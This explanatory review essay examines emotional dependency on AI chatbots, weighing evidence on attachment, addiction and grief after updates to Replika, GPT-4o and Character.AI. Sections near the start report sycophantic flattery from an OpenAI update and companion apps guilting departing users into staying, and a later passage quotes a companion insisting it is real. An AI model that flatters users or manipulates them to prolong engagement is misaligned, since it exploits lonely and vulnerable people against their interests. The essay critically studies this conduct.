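Evidence on whether companies mean to make people dependent differs from one feature to another. Rocher and colleagues write that major AI platforms and companion apps increasingly design their chatbots to be warm, friendly and empathetic, so warmth is at least partly deliberate. Sycophancy looks more like a by-product. OpenAI published guidelines against flattering users, but its training still produced a model that flattered them. The company has a motive to call this an accident, but its account also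 includes the embarrassing admission that it released the update despite its testers' unease. It could have made that decision without wanting users to become dependent, simply by trusting their approval more than its own staff's doubts.

The manipulative goodbyes are harder to classify. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the apps' goals explain the difference between Flourish and the rest, and companies that earn money from engagement have a motive to keep users from leaving. But the researchers saw only the replies, not the instructions given to the models. A model trained on thousands of stories about jealous lovers may generate "don't go" without being instructed to, especially when it plays a possessive character, and on three of the apps the researchers chose from popular characters. Flourish also differs from the other apps in ways besides its business model. The two apps with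 the lowest rates, Flourish and Chai, were also the ones the researchers reached through a programming interface instead of the ordinary app, which may have affected the replies.

Internal documents could settle whether a company instructed its chatbot to plead with departing users, as could a test of the same character with and without the company's instructions. Intent matters less once the company knows what its product does. An executive who reads about the pleading and leaves the chatbot unchanged has chosen to let it continue, whatever its origin.

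Users rate warm and agreeable chatbots more highly, so companies can say they are giving people what they want. An adult who prefers a friendly tone to a formal one hardly needs protection from it. But these ratings mostly reflect what people want at the time, and some users have few alternatives. Vecchione and colleagues compare a $20 monthly subscription with therapy, which one participant could not afford at $200. Many participants worried about becoming dependent or hearing only one side, but recognizing the problem seldom led them to stop.

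A second reply is that companies lose users if their chatbots are too warm. The British trial supports this, but it also found that liking and attachment peaked at the same moderate level of warmth. A company that adjusts its chatbot until users like it best would therefore also make attachment about as strong as it can be. Competition can be expected to remove overly warm chatbots, but not the moderately warm ones that foster the most attachment.

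Companies also face some consequences when they harm users. OpenAI had to publicly withdraw its update. Singh and colleagues cite lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI's maker over the suicides of teenagers who had talked to their chatbots at length. In the goodbye experiments, people who read that the chatbot needed them or had grabbed their arm were more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) added that people who see a reply as manipulative become less curious about what comes next. But hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people longest, did not measurably increase their inclination to quit, warn others or hold the company liable, so user resentment alone would not give a company a reason to drop it.

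## Is the bond attachment, addiction or neither?

When ChatGPT goes down and the nurse lies awake, she may be missing it as she would miss a friend, craving it as a smoker craves a cigarette, or just annoyed at losing a useful service. The difference affects what would help her. She needs time and sympathy if she is grieving, may need help to stop if she is addicted, and only needs the service back if she is annoyed.

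De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four markers of attachment: they seek closeness to the chatbot, turn to it for comfort, use it as a secure base from which to explore, and suffer when they lose it. The evidence is strongest for suffering after loss and weakest for use as a secure base.

### Closeness and comfort

In a survey that De Freitas describes, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to strangers, colleagues and close friends, and ranked only a close family member above it. ChatGPT users in a similar survey ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Most emotional use takes place on general assistants, so many people who confide in a chatbot may not feel this closeness.

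Feeling close to a chatbot is also different from seeking closeness to it. A frightened toddler runs specifically to his mother, whereas someone who chats with Replika at lunch and in bed may do so because her phone is within reach. Better evidence comes from people who would go to some trouble to keep a particular chatbot. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people in China who already had an emotional connection with an AI. Ten were willing to retrain their AI from scratch if it became unavailable.

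De Freitas reports experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another team's study, people who texted a chatbot every day got less relief than people who texted a randomly assigned peer. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and De Freitas notes that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

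To count as what attachment researchers call a safe haven, a chatbot must be where a person turns when something goes wrong, not just a source of comfort. The loneliness experiments assigned people to talk to a chatbot, so they show that it can comfort people but not that people seek it out for comfort. Twenty of the 52 Chinese interviewees did describe confiding in their chatbots when upset, but Chen and colleagues had recruited interviewees for their emotional involvement with chatbots.

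### The secure base

If the chatbot were a secure base for the nurse, it would make her bolder elsewhere, and she might apply for a day job. De Freitas calls the evidence for this marker the most tentative of the four. His main example is a six-week study of college students, in which those who got a wellness chatbot became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than those who got nothing. The greater connection to the university is encouraging because it concerns life outside the app. But a running club might have had the same effect, and the chatbot may have helped by suggesting that they go out more, which doesn't require a bond.

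He also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18% of whom had used AI companions to practice social interactions. But this doesn't show that the companions made them feel secure, since people can also rehearse a difficult conversation in front of a mirror. In a third study, people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with other people, but they judged those effects themselves.

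Developmental psychologists can observe whether a toddler plays more freely when his mother is in the room. None of these studies tested the equivalent for chatbots, which is whether people take on more challenges when they can talk to one than when they can't. This matters because a bond that comforted people and distressed them when it ended, but never made them bolder, would look much more like emotional dependency than healthy attachment.

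### Mourning or disappointment

In the month-long British trial, people grew sadder about ending their conversations, but the researchers had arranged both the conversations and the ending. *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) examines what happened when companies changed chatbots that people had chosen themselves.

The first change came in February 2023, when Replika abruptly stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) recounts that Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the company also removed the feature for adult subscribers in other countries. Some of these subscribers felt that a partner had rejected them. The second change, announced in advance, came in August 2025, when OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from its GPT-4 models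 to GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT and compared the 30 days before each change with the 30 days after. They classified each post as positive or negative and recorded its main emotion and whether it mentioned loss or mental health. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Those who described it as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its return and to write about poor mental health. Among posts about losing such a bond, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum used terms like "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope". Using these terms doesn't establish a diagnosis, and people also call a bad update depressing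 when they are only annoyed by it.

A surge of complaints doesn't by itself show grief, since people also complain when a bank redesigns its app. The researchers therefore asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion and other things they were fond of, such as a favorite app, a brand, a game character, a voice assistant, a car or a pet. For each loss, users rated separately how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn. They expected to be about as disappointed over the companion as over the rest, but to mourn it less than a pet and more than anything else.

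This comparison is the best evidence that the bond is more than satisfaction with a product. If users merely thought Replika was an unusually good app, they should have expected to be unusually disappointed by losing it, and they did not. However, they were only imagining the loss, and people can misjudge how they will feel. The survey also covered only active users, so it missed anyone who had grown bored and left.

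Both real updates also took away something pleasant. A man who paid for erotic roleplay has a reason to be angry when it stops, whether or not he loves the character, and a user whose chatbot flatters her less may resent that too. The product-incentives explanation predicts these complaints. De Freitas and his colleagues also ran controlled experiments, and concluded that users suffer when an update disrupts the chatbot's perceived identity. A real update that made a chatbot warmer but unfamiliar would test this further, because users who wanted only warmth would be pleased, while attached users would still miss the old character.

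The loss of GPT-4o, a model many users were fond of, is the more surprising case because OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a general assistant. Chen and colleagues cite reports that users in several online communities described grief and personal loss when OpenAI retired the model. Yet ChatGPT users in De Freitas's survey felt less close to ChatGPT than to any person, and the reaction on Reddit was smaller than it was for Replika. Most users had probably lost a tool they liked, while a minority had lost something closer to a friend. De Freitas told Boles that people who post on Reddit probably react more strongly than the average user. He suspects that their circumstances, such as having few friends offline, combine with the apps' design to cause the grief.

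### The sceptics' case

Impram, Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they accept these connections can mean a great deal to people. But they found that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. They instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

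Attachment and addiction both have demanding definitions. To establish attachment in the strict sense, a study would have to find all four markers in the same people, directed at the same chatbot. The evidence above comes from different groups of users. One group feels close to Replika, another is less lonely after a chat, and a third posts angrily about an update. One or two markers are not enough, because a person can feel comforted in a favorite café and miss it when it closes without being attached to it.

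Researchers also disagree about whether a chatbot is the right sort of partner for attachment. *Human-AI attachment* (Shu, Lai and He, 2026) defines the bond as one-way and notes that some researchers think the field has drifted from the classic meaning of "attachment". A chatbot also can't physically protect its user the way a mother can carry her child away from danger. But a one-way bond may still work like attachment for the person who has it. The paper cites a study in which nursing-home residents became about as attached to a robot dog as to a living one, although they gave the robot a lower social status.

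The requirements for addiction are stricter. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. The nearest recognized condition is gaming disorder. To meet the World Health Organization's definition, a person must have lost control over gaming, put it increasingly ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continued despite harm, typically over 12 months. Neither a survey taken on one day nor a four-week trial can establish such a pattern. Showing that chatbot addiction is a *distinct* condition requires further evidence, because someone who can't stop talking to a persona may have a general problem with phone or internet use that now includes the chatbot.

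Longer studies are scarce. RC Trust's *Only time will tell* describes a review by Pi and Hunter of 17 studies that followed users of AI companions over time. Most compared only the start with the end rather than tracking how behavior or wellbeing changed along the way, which makes it hard to see a bond forming gradually.

Impram and Szabo's review covers only twelve studies, and people may bond differently with a physical robot than with a persona on a phone. It is a narrative review, so the reviewers weighed the studies by judgment instead of combining their results statistically. Most importantly, failing to show attachment doesn't prove that it is absent. The review gives good reason to avoid describing chatbot users in general with the words "attachment" and "addiction", but it can't rule out that either word fits some of them.

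### People who call themselves addicted

Some users say they are addicted. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, partly in reply to critics who see too little evidence of harm. They compared these accounts with the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioral addiction. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), changes their mood (mood modification), has to increase to have the same effect (tolerance), leaves them feeling bad when they stop (withdrawal), interferes with the rest of their life (conflict), and draws them back after they try to give it up (relapse).

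Someone newly in love would meet the first four criteria. She thinks about her boyfriend all day, cheers up when he calls, wants to see him more and more, and is miserable when he goes away. Conflict and relapse are therefore the main signs that distinguish an addiction from a strong bond, and Shen and colleagues found both. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that their findings include users whose preoccupation interfered with daily responsibilities and users who had tried to quit and failed.

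The researchers attribute chatbots' appeal to what they call the AI genie, a program that gives people exactly what they ask for with almost no effort. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) gives the examples of a celebrity in love with the user and a book character brought to life. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* similarly argues for the addiction reading because chatbots share features with established behavioral addictions, including constant availability, quick personal feedback and little social risk.

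Shen and colleagues sort the accounts into three types: escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and epistemic rabbit holes. Only the second is mainly about a relationship. A man who stays up until four in the morning directing a fantasy epic or asking questions about the Roman army may be unable to stop, even if he doesn't feel that anybody is there. So a person can have a problem that resembles addiction without being attached to the chatbot. Replika users who would mourn a companion, meanwhile, may still keep their jobs and sleep well.

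These accounts can't show how common these experiences are. The researchers searched for posts using words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession" and selected the relevant ones by hand, so they found people who thought they had a problem. Nobody examined the writers or checked their accounts. Some may have used "addicted" loosely, as people do about their phones, but someone who has repeatedly tried and failed to quit means more than that.

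### Grief or withdrawal

Researchers can also interpret the same reaction differently. The mourning study treats users' distress over Replika's 2023 update as separation distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* draws on a different study of the same episode. It likens users' grief, anger and sense of loss to withdrawal, and suggests that chatbot use can produce patterns similar to a behavioral addiction.

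If the bond is an addiction, a user who loses a companion should settle for any chatbot that offers the same experience, as a smoker who runs out of his usual brand will take another. If it is an attachment to a particular companion, a substitute would not end the distress. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users who lost a companion exported their conversations, noted down its personality traits and wrote instructions to recreate it on another platform. Others refused to use any chatbot afterwards. Neither response looks much like craving, although a person might also avoid all chatbots because he is afraid of becoming addicted again.

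A systematic review selected 14 studies from 1,450 records, all on users whose companion had changed or disappeared. Users often described separation distress, depressive symptoms and isolation, and spoke of the loss in terms of death. This loss may be harder to recover from than others for two reasons. When an update changes a companion's character, the app is still there but the companion seems gone, so the loss has no clear end. Friends may also find the grief ridiculous, which leaves the user to mourn alone.

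Alcívar Ponce and colleagues rated 13 of the 14 studies as high in quality. But they accepted only studies of dependency or grief after a disruption, so users who weren't troubled were unlikely to be represented. They also searched only for papers that were free to read. They conclude, with suitable caution, that people describe their reactions in similar terms to a breakup, but that the evidence doesn't establish a clinical disorder. This is compatible with the review by the sceptics, who ask for proof of attachment, because Alcívar Ponce and colleagues mostly collect accounts of distress.

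To separate these possibilities, the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests measuring how badly people cope when one particular relationship is interrupted, and testing whether this predicts lasting distress or trouble in daily life better than their general dependence on AI does. If it did, the particular companion would matter, as attachment theory holds. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not as a new syndrome.

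### What questionnaires can measure

Most research on the bond relies on questionnaires. Chen and colleagues, at Beijing Normal University, based theirs, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), on users' own descriptions. They drew 49 statements from their 52 interviews and asked 673 Chinese users of conversational AI to rate each one from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). They then used factor analysis, which identifies groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and kept 20 statements in four groups of five.

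| Part of the scale | What it covers | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional realism | Feeling that the bond is genuine | "I believe the AI genuinely cares about me." |
| Separation anxiety | Fear of losing the AI | "I would feel heartbroken if the AI could not recognize me" after an update |
| Emotional investment | Confiding in the AI and comforting it | "I often proactively share my daily life with the AI." |
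| Romantic intimacy | Experiencing the bond as romance | "I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI." |

People who regarded the AI as a tool or assistant had an average score of 2.23, compared with 3.59 for those who saw it as a confidant and 4.17 for those who called it a friend, partner or family member. Scores correlated more strongly with the share of conversations that were emotional (0.44) than with daily time spent talking to the AI (0.27). This supports the distinction between bonding with a chatbot and using it a lot.

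The difference between the groups is less meaningful than it looks, because people who have just described an AI as a friend or lover will naturally agree that it cares about them. Chen and colleagues also dropped every statement worded in the opposite direction, such as one that the AI is only a program, because answers to these clustered separately from the rest. With only positive statements left, people who tend to agree with any survey statement will seem more bonded than they are.

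Most of the separation items are about how people think they would feel, so they have the same weakness as the imagined losses in the mourning study. One of them, about getting upset when the AI fails to understand, doesn't concern separation. None of the 20 items covers whether the AI makes people bolder in the rest of their lives, so the scale doesn't measure the secure base. Chen and colleagues don't claim to measure attachment in the strict sense, or to judge whether a bond is healthy. High scorers were also more likely to say that talking to the AI gave their lives meaning and made them optimistic.

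Scales that aim to measure dependence may cover too many users to identify the ones in trouble. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. Researchers have adapted many such scales from work on gaming or social media, and some count a person who needs a chatbot to write reports as dependent, along with one who needs it to get through the night. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* lists attachment as a concept adjacent to dependence. A scale with questions about loss of control and harm might better distinguish the two, but researchers would still have to check the answers against what people do when the chatbot is unavailable.

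### The sale of Character.AI

A chatbot company can also fail, and its characters may disappear with it. Character.AI went into bankruptcy in 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls the buyer a "mystery company". Disney is to pay $20 million for a license to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

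Under the agreement, adult users keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The accounts of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer, so any teenager still attached to a character there will presumably lose it. The company has known for some time that its users fear such losses. In 2025, according to Shen and colleagues, Character.AI warned people who were about to delete their accounts that they would lose their characters, their memories and "the love that we shared".

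For adults, the sale may be a better test of attachment than the updates to Replika and ChatGPT. Attached users should hardly mind a change of owner if the new one leaves the characters alone. If the new owner replaces the model behind the characters, users will keep all their old conversations, but the characters may no longer seem like the same ones. If the new model is as good as the old one, only users who were attached to a character should grieve.

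## Why emotional dependency is not the same as overestimating AI

Capability overestimation is a belief that an AI system can do more, or do it more reliably, than it actually can. Emotional dependency is a bond with a chatbot and a habit of managing one's feelings through it. Evidence can correct an overestimate because it is a false belief, but a need for comfort is neither true nor false. Many warnings about chatbots treat the two as one problem, though a Character.AI user could grieve for a persona without ever having trusted it to be accurate.

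### The photographer and the nurse

Suppose an American photographer asks ChatGPT whether he can deduct his daily drive from home to the studio he rents. The reply is fluent and confident, but wrong. He claims the deduction without checking, and a year later he owes back tax and a penalty. He is annoyed, takes his next return to an accountant and doesn't miss the chatbot.

The nurse, by contrast, has caught ChatGPT making several mistakes. It once gave her the wrong notice period for her lease, and she would never let it work out a drug dose. She knows it will probably take her side in any quarrel. She still talks to it every morning before she sleeps, and can't sleep when it is down. Figures on how often chatbots get facts wrong might have helped the photographer avoid his penalty, but they would not make her less dependent on ChatGPT.

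| | Capability overestimation | Emotional dependency |
|---|---|---|
| **What it consists of** | A false belief about how well the system performs | A bond, and reliance on the chatbot to manage feelings |
| **What produces it** | Fluent and confident answers, marketing, earlier successes on easier questions | Repeated relief, felt understanding, constant availability, a lack of other support |
| **How it shows** | The user acts on answers without checking them | The user is distressed without the chatbot, or gives up other support |
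| **What should correct it** | Evidence of errors, and a habit of checking | Other sources of relief and company, or changes to the product |

Whether someone overestimates an AI depends on the system as well as the user. If next year's model gets nearly every tax question right, the photographer's trust in it will be justified, even though he hasn't changed his mind. A better model would not end the nurse's dependency, and might comfort her even more effectively.

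It is less clear whether believing that a chatbot has feelings counts as overestimating AI. The belief concerns what the system is rather than how well it performs, and someone could think ChatGPT has feelings without thinking it very capable, or the reverse. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, notes that most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious. He worries that people who sincerely believe they are may also trust them too much. Experiments would have to establish whether this belief and excessive trust go together.

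### Trust without a bond

People can trust a machine too much without having any feelings about it. Freire and colleagues describe three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people worked on reasoning problems and could consult an AI assistant. Accurate advice improved their scores, but faulty advice made them score worse than people without an assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

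*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested whether people who believe a chatbot has feelings also tend to trust its answers. In the experiment, 410 American adults judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw advice they thought came from ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the participants themselves. Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of having ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

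When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 58% of the time, which did not make them more accurate. Those who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched more often, while those who thought it had more feelings switched slightly less often. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI were more likely to think ChatGPT was conscious, but they also switched slightly less often, so they were, if anything, less willing to defer to a chatbot on questions of fact.

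This result is a correlation. Colombatto and colleagues point out that belief in a chatbot's feelings may matter more for advice about a marriage than for a factual question such as the population of Colombia. People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general, but they didn't follow it more often, so a survey of trust alone would not have shown this difference.

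Some researchers put emotional dependency and overestimating AI in one category. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) classified 695 documented incidents and found "unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency" in 54 of them. One involved a 14-year-old boy who became intensely attached to a Character.AI companion, withdrew from his family and friends, and died by suicide. Another involved a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his fatal trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

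Wang and colleagues group these cases because in both, repeated reliance displaced human relationships or judgment. That describes the outcome fairly, but the causes have little in common. Autopilot did not comfort the driver, and the boy's attachment did not depend on the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. The driver's case also shows that overestimation can be hard to correct. The car gave him seven visual and six audible warnings, but after months of uneventful driving, he may have come to believe he could ignore them.

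### A bond without trust

The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues provides the best evidence that a chatbot can strengthen a user's bond with it without seeming more capable. On 100-point scales, users of the warm versions felt about 10 points more understood than users of the cold ones, but rated the chatbot only 0.2 points more helpful. The confidence interval for helpfulness runs from −1.9 to 2.3, so a difference much larger than two points is unlikely. If people had felt understood because they thought the warm chatbot was more capable, they should also have rated it more helpful.

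The difference between reliance and helpfulness was even clearer when people were compared by topic. Those who discussed their own lives found the chatbot less helpful than those who debated policy, but scored almost 9 points higher on reliance. The reliance gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Some of this gap came from how reliance was measured. The score covered both wanting to talk to the AI about problems between sessions and having used its information or acted on its advice, and someone who debates rail policy has fewer chances to act on what the chatbot tells her.

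How helpful users find a chatbot is also only a rough measure of how capable they believe it is. A user may find a chatbot helpful and still expect it to make mistakes, as the nurse does.

Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 people who relied on a chatbot, and many of them had a low opinion of its judgment. They called its flattery "glazing", and several had written standing instructions telling it to stop. One wished it would fight back more, since not all of her ideas were brilliant. The researchers followed some participants over six months. Eight kept a diary for four weeks, and some shared their conversations.

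The man with the romantic persona showed several of the signs of dependency, although he had few illusions about the system's reliability or its feelings. He told it, "I know you're not real, but I really, really wish you were here". He took what it said "with a grain of salt" and said he had to rein in its eagerness to please. When he cut back after using it for hours at a time, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and concluded that he was addicted. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he felt the company had "lobotomized" his companion. He tried to rebuild her on another platform and got what he called "a xerox of a Xerox".

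Other participants saw that the conversations themselves did them little good. One woman said the chatbot encouraged her to dissect every situation when she could probably have moved on a lot faster. Another found that its constant questions made her spiral, and only a conversation with a human therapist settled the matter. Participants often kept using the chatbot because giving it up meant losing support that was cheap, immediate and free of judgment. For this reason, Vecchione and colleagues warn against treating continued use as a sign of trust.

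Eighteen volunteers can't show how common this is, and people who agree to keep a diary about their chatbot use may be more reflective than most. Only one participant described a romance. But the man with the persona wasn't among the least dependent people in the study, although we would expect him to be if dependency required an inflated view of the chatbot.

### Two routes to the same score

Surveys can test in a larger group whether practical and emotional reliance are distinct. *Unpacking AI Chatbot Dependency* (2025) surveyed 354 adult chatbot users in China that summer. Its model has two routes to dependency. In one, people who want information or efficiency come to rely on the chatbot for thinking and decisions, which the paper calls cognitive reliance. In the other, people who are lonely or anxious, or who want company, become emotionally attached.

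Both routes predicted dependency, with standardized coefficients of 0.47 for cognitive reliance and 0.36 for emotional attachment. If two users are equally attached to their chatbots but one scores a standard deviation higher on cognitive reliance, the model predicts that user will score about half a standard deviation higher on dependency. Among the motives, the desire for information was the strongest predictor of cognitive reliance (0.42), and loneliness was the strongest predictor of attachment (0.39). Wanting entertainment had no clear effect.

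The photographer and the nurse could therefore get the same dependency score for different reasons. But the model only included paths from practical motives to cognitive reliance and from emotional motives to attachment. The study didn't test whether lonely people also hand over more of their decisions, so it can't show that the routes are fully separate. Everyone answered all the questions at one time, so the data can't show whether loneliness came before the attachment.

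Another questionnaire, the LLM-D12, measures the two kinds of reliance, instrumental and relationship dependency, with six items each. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) gives examples of both. One instrumental item is "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy", and one relationship item is "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others". *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) found that the two kinds of dependency were related but distinct in a sample of 386 Spanish users, as earlier studies had found in English and Arabic.

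Neither survey measures overestimation directly. A programmer who relies on a chatbot all day because it is good at programming, and tests everything it writes, would score high on cognitive reliance without overestimating it. To detect overestimation, researchers would have to compare how often users expect the chatbot to be right with how often it actually is.

### How one can lead to the other

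In the Spanish sample, people who scored higher on either kind of dependency also trusted their chatbot more. Tran and colleagues measured trust with eight questions, which covered privacy and fairness as well as accuracy, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the user overrates the chatbot's answers. But a bond could plausibly make a user less critical. Freire and colleagues suggest that users may give bad advice more weight when it comes from what feels like a trusted confidant. The nurse might check a drug dose in a reference book but accept without question the chatbot's claim that her sister is jealous of her, which she can't look up.

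The British trial shows that a chatbot's manner can change what people think it is. Each week, participants rated their AI on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend". Users of warm versions rated it about 14 points closer to "friend" than users of cold ones, one of the largest effects in the trial, though the average rating was still on the tool side. These ratings hardly changed after the first week, while sadness at stopping continued to rise. This suggests that seeing the chatbot as a friend was not the whole reason for the sadness.

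At the end of the month, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how conscious AI assistants *seem* during a conversation and, separately, whether they *are* conscious. Warm versions raised the first rating by 11 points and the second by about 5. The second measure also covered whether AI has emotions, is aware of its own existence, gets upset when insulted and is pleased when thanked. Most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious. A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on that belief a month later.

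Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the warm conversations must have caused the change in belief. Using the chatbot therefore caused at least some of the misjudgment about what it is, whereas the mistaken-belief view holds that the misjudgment comes first and leads to dependency. The trial doesn't prove that attachment produced the belief, because the warm versions also claimed to have emotions and experiences of their own, and some people may have believed those claims.

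Companion apps can make such claims more forcefully. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one user's companion told her that its existence "was simply the truth" and did not depend on her believing in it. A user who accepts this has a false belief that she might never have formed without the relationship, and that belief could make leaving harder.

### Do users lose awareness that it is a machine?

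People in long relationships with chatbots sometimes say they forget what they are talking to. A young man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said that when he is depressed, "I start thinking that he's a real person", though he added that this was not true. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), the sense that a companion is real develops gradually. Users know at the start that the AI is virtual, but at moments the distinction between virtual and real becomes less clear to them, such as when the AI seems to want their attention or says something that matches a private memory.

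Awareness could fade in this way without any change in belief. When the nurse opens the app, she knows that a program will generate the reply. Then she reads about her quarrel and thinks about her sister rather than the software, and the relief she feels is real. If a friend asked her that afternoon whether ChatGPT cares about her, she would sincerely say no. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) cites what Konijn and colleagues (2025) call emotion-driven realism, in which real emotions can take precedence over the knowledge that the other party is artificial, so that the exchange feels real.

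Something similar happens to a man who cries when a character dies in a film. He still knows the character is fictional, but he isn't thinking about the actors. However, the film ends after two hours and isn't about his own life, while the nurse can resume her conversation at any time, and it concerns people she will see on Sunday.

"Loss of awareness" fits some of these moments but describes the whole relationship poorly, because many users report knowing that their companion is artificial while still feeling attached to it. A man in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* sent his companion photos of the terrible meals at his workplace, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said that both of them knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". A member of the online community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him". *The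 Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reports that Smith, Bradbury and Karney call this state "dual consciousness".

One woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* modeled her companion on a man she had a crush on and wrote into its instructions that he did not like her. The paper gives her as an example of how rejection can make a companion feel more real, even though she must have known that she had scripted the rejection herself.

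Some users know that the chatbot is a machine but disagree with other people about whether that matters. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said, "I don't think love has to be limited to a real person".

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) points out that users may correctly notice that a companion has adapted to them but misunderstand how. The nurse is right that ChatGPT now asks better questions about her family. If she thinks this is because it has grown closer to her, and not because the app has saved more notes, she misunderstands its memory but still knows it is a machine.

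A minority do come to hold plainly false beliefs. Of the 16 young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, four had wondered or firmly believed that they could share a reality with their companion outside the device, in this life or the next. One had thought his companion had come into the real world to find him. For these four, awareness of the AI's limits was not merely in the background. All 16 were in romantic relationships with AI, so the proportion is weak evidence about other users.

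Peters draws finer distinctions, listing ten attitudes that might lead someone to say a chatbot is conscious, from pretence for gain, through playing along in imagination, to belief and delusion. Much of what users describe resembles playing along, which people can do while believing the chatbot is not conscious. But he also notes that people's reactions can conflict with what they sincerely say. A user may deny that chatbots feel anything and still feel guilty after insulting one. Surveys so far have relied on what people report, so Peters suggests measuring such reactions indirectly, for instance by timing how quickly people associate chatbots with words for consciousness.

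The trial's results also suggest, on a larger scale, that people's impressions of AI can change a good deal while their stated beliefs change less. Ratings of how conscious AI seems moved about twice as far as belief that it is conscious, and the two were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3. The belief still shifted by 5 points in a month, which is small but real.

Researchers may have missed some of what happens during a conversation because they questioned users afterwards. Kirk and colleagues asked about consciousness after the last conversation had ended, and interviewers ask people to look back, often on months of use. Researchers could instead interrupt users in the middle of an upsetting exchange and ask what they think they are talking to. A user who had lost awareness that she was talking to an AI would be startled by the question, while one who had known all along would answer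 it and resume the conversation.

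## Losing sight of what a mental health chatbot cannot do

The nurse knows ChatGPT makes mistakes, but she could still misjudge what kind of help it gives her. It has comforted her through a quarrel and a run of bad shifts, so if she began to think about suicide, she might expect it to help with that too. This would be the therapeutic misconception that Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon warn about.

The term "therapeutic misconception" comes from research ethics. Patients who join a clinical trial often assume that the doctors will do whatever is best for them, although the trial is meant to test whether a treatment works. The mistake is natural, since their own doctor may have invited them to take part. Users can similarly mistake a kind and attentive chatbot for ordinary care.

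Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon invented a patient, Jane, to show how the mistake happens. Jane loses her job and can't afford weekly therapy, so her therapist suggests a chatbot for $10 a month. It tracks her mood and offers exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. Jane feels much better after a month and tells the chatbot things she never told her therapist. Later, a new job makes her depressed, and she tells the chatbot she is thinking of suicide. It asks how severe her depression is, recommends exercises, lists hotlines and alerts her therapist, who calls her. Jane is disappointed that the chatbot could do so little.

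The nurse's good month was evidence that the chatbot could comfort her, but not that it could handle a crisis. Users easily confuse the two because they can judge only the comfort for themselves. The nurse knows within seconds whether a reply has soothed her, but a reply that overlooks a symptom a psychiatrist would have asked about will feel just as kind.

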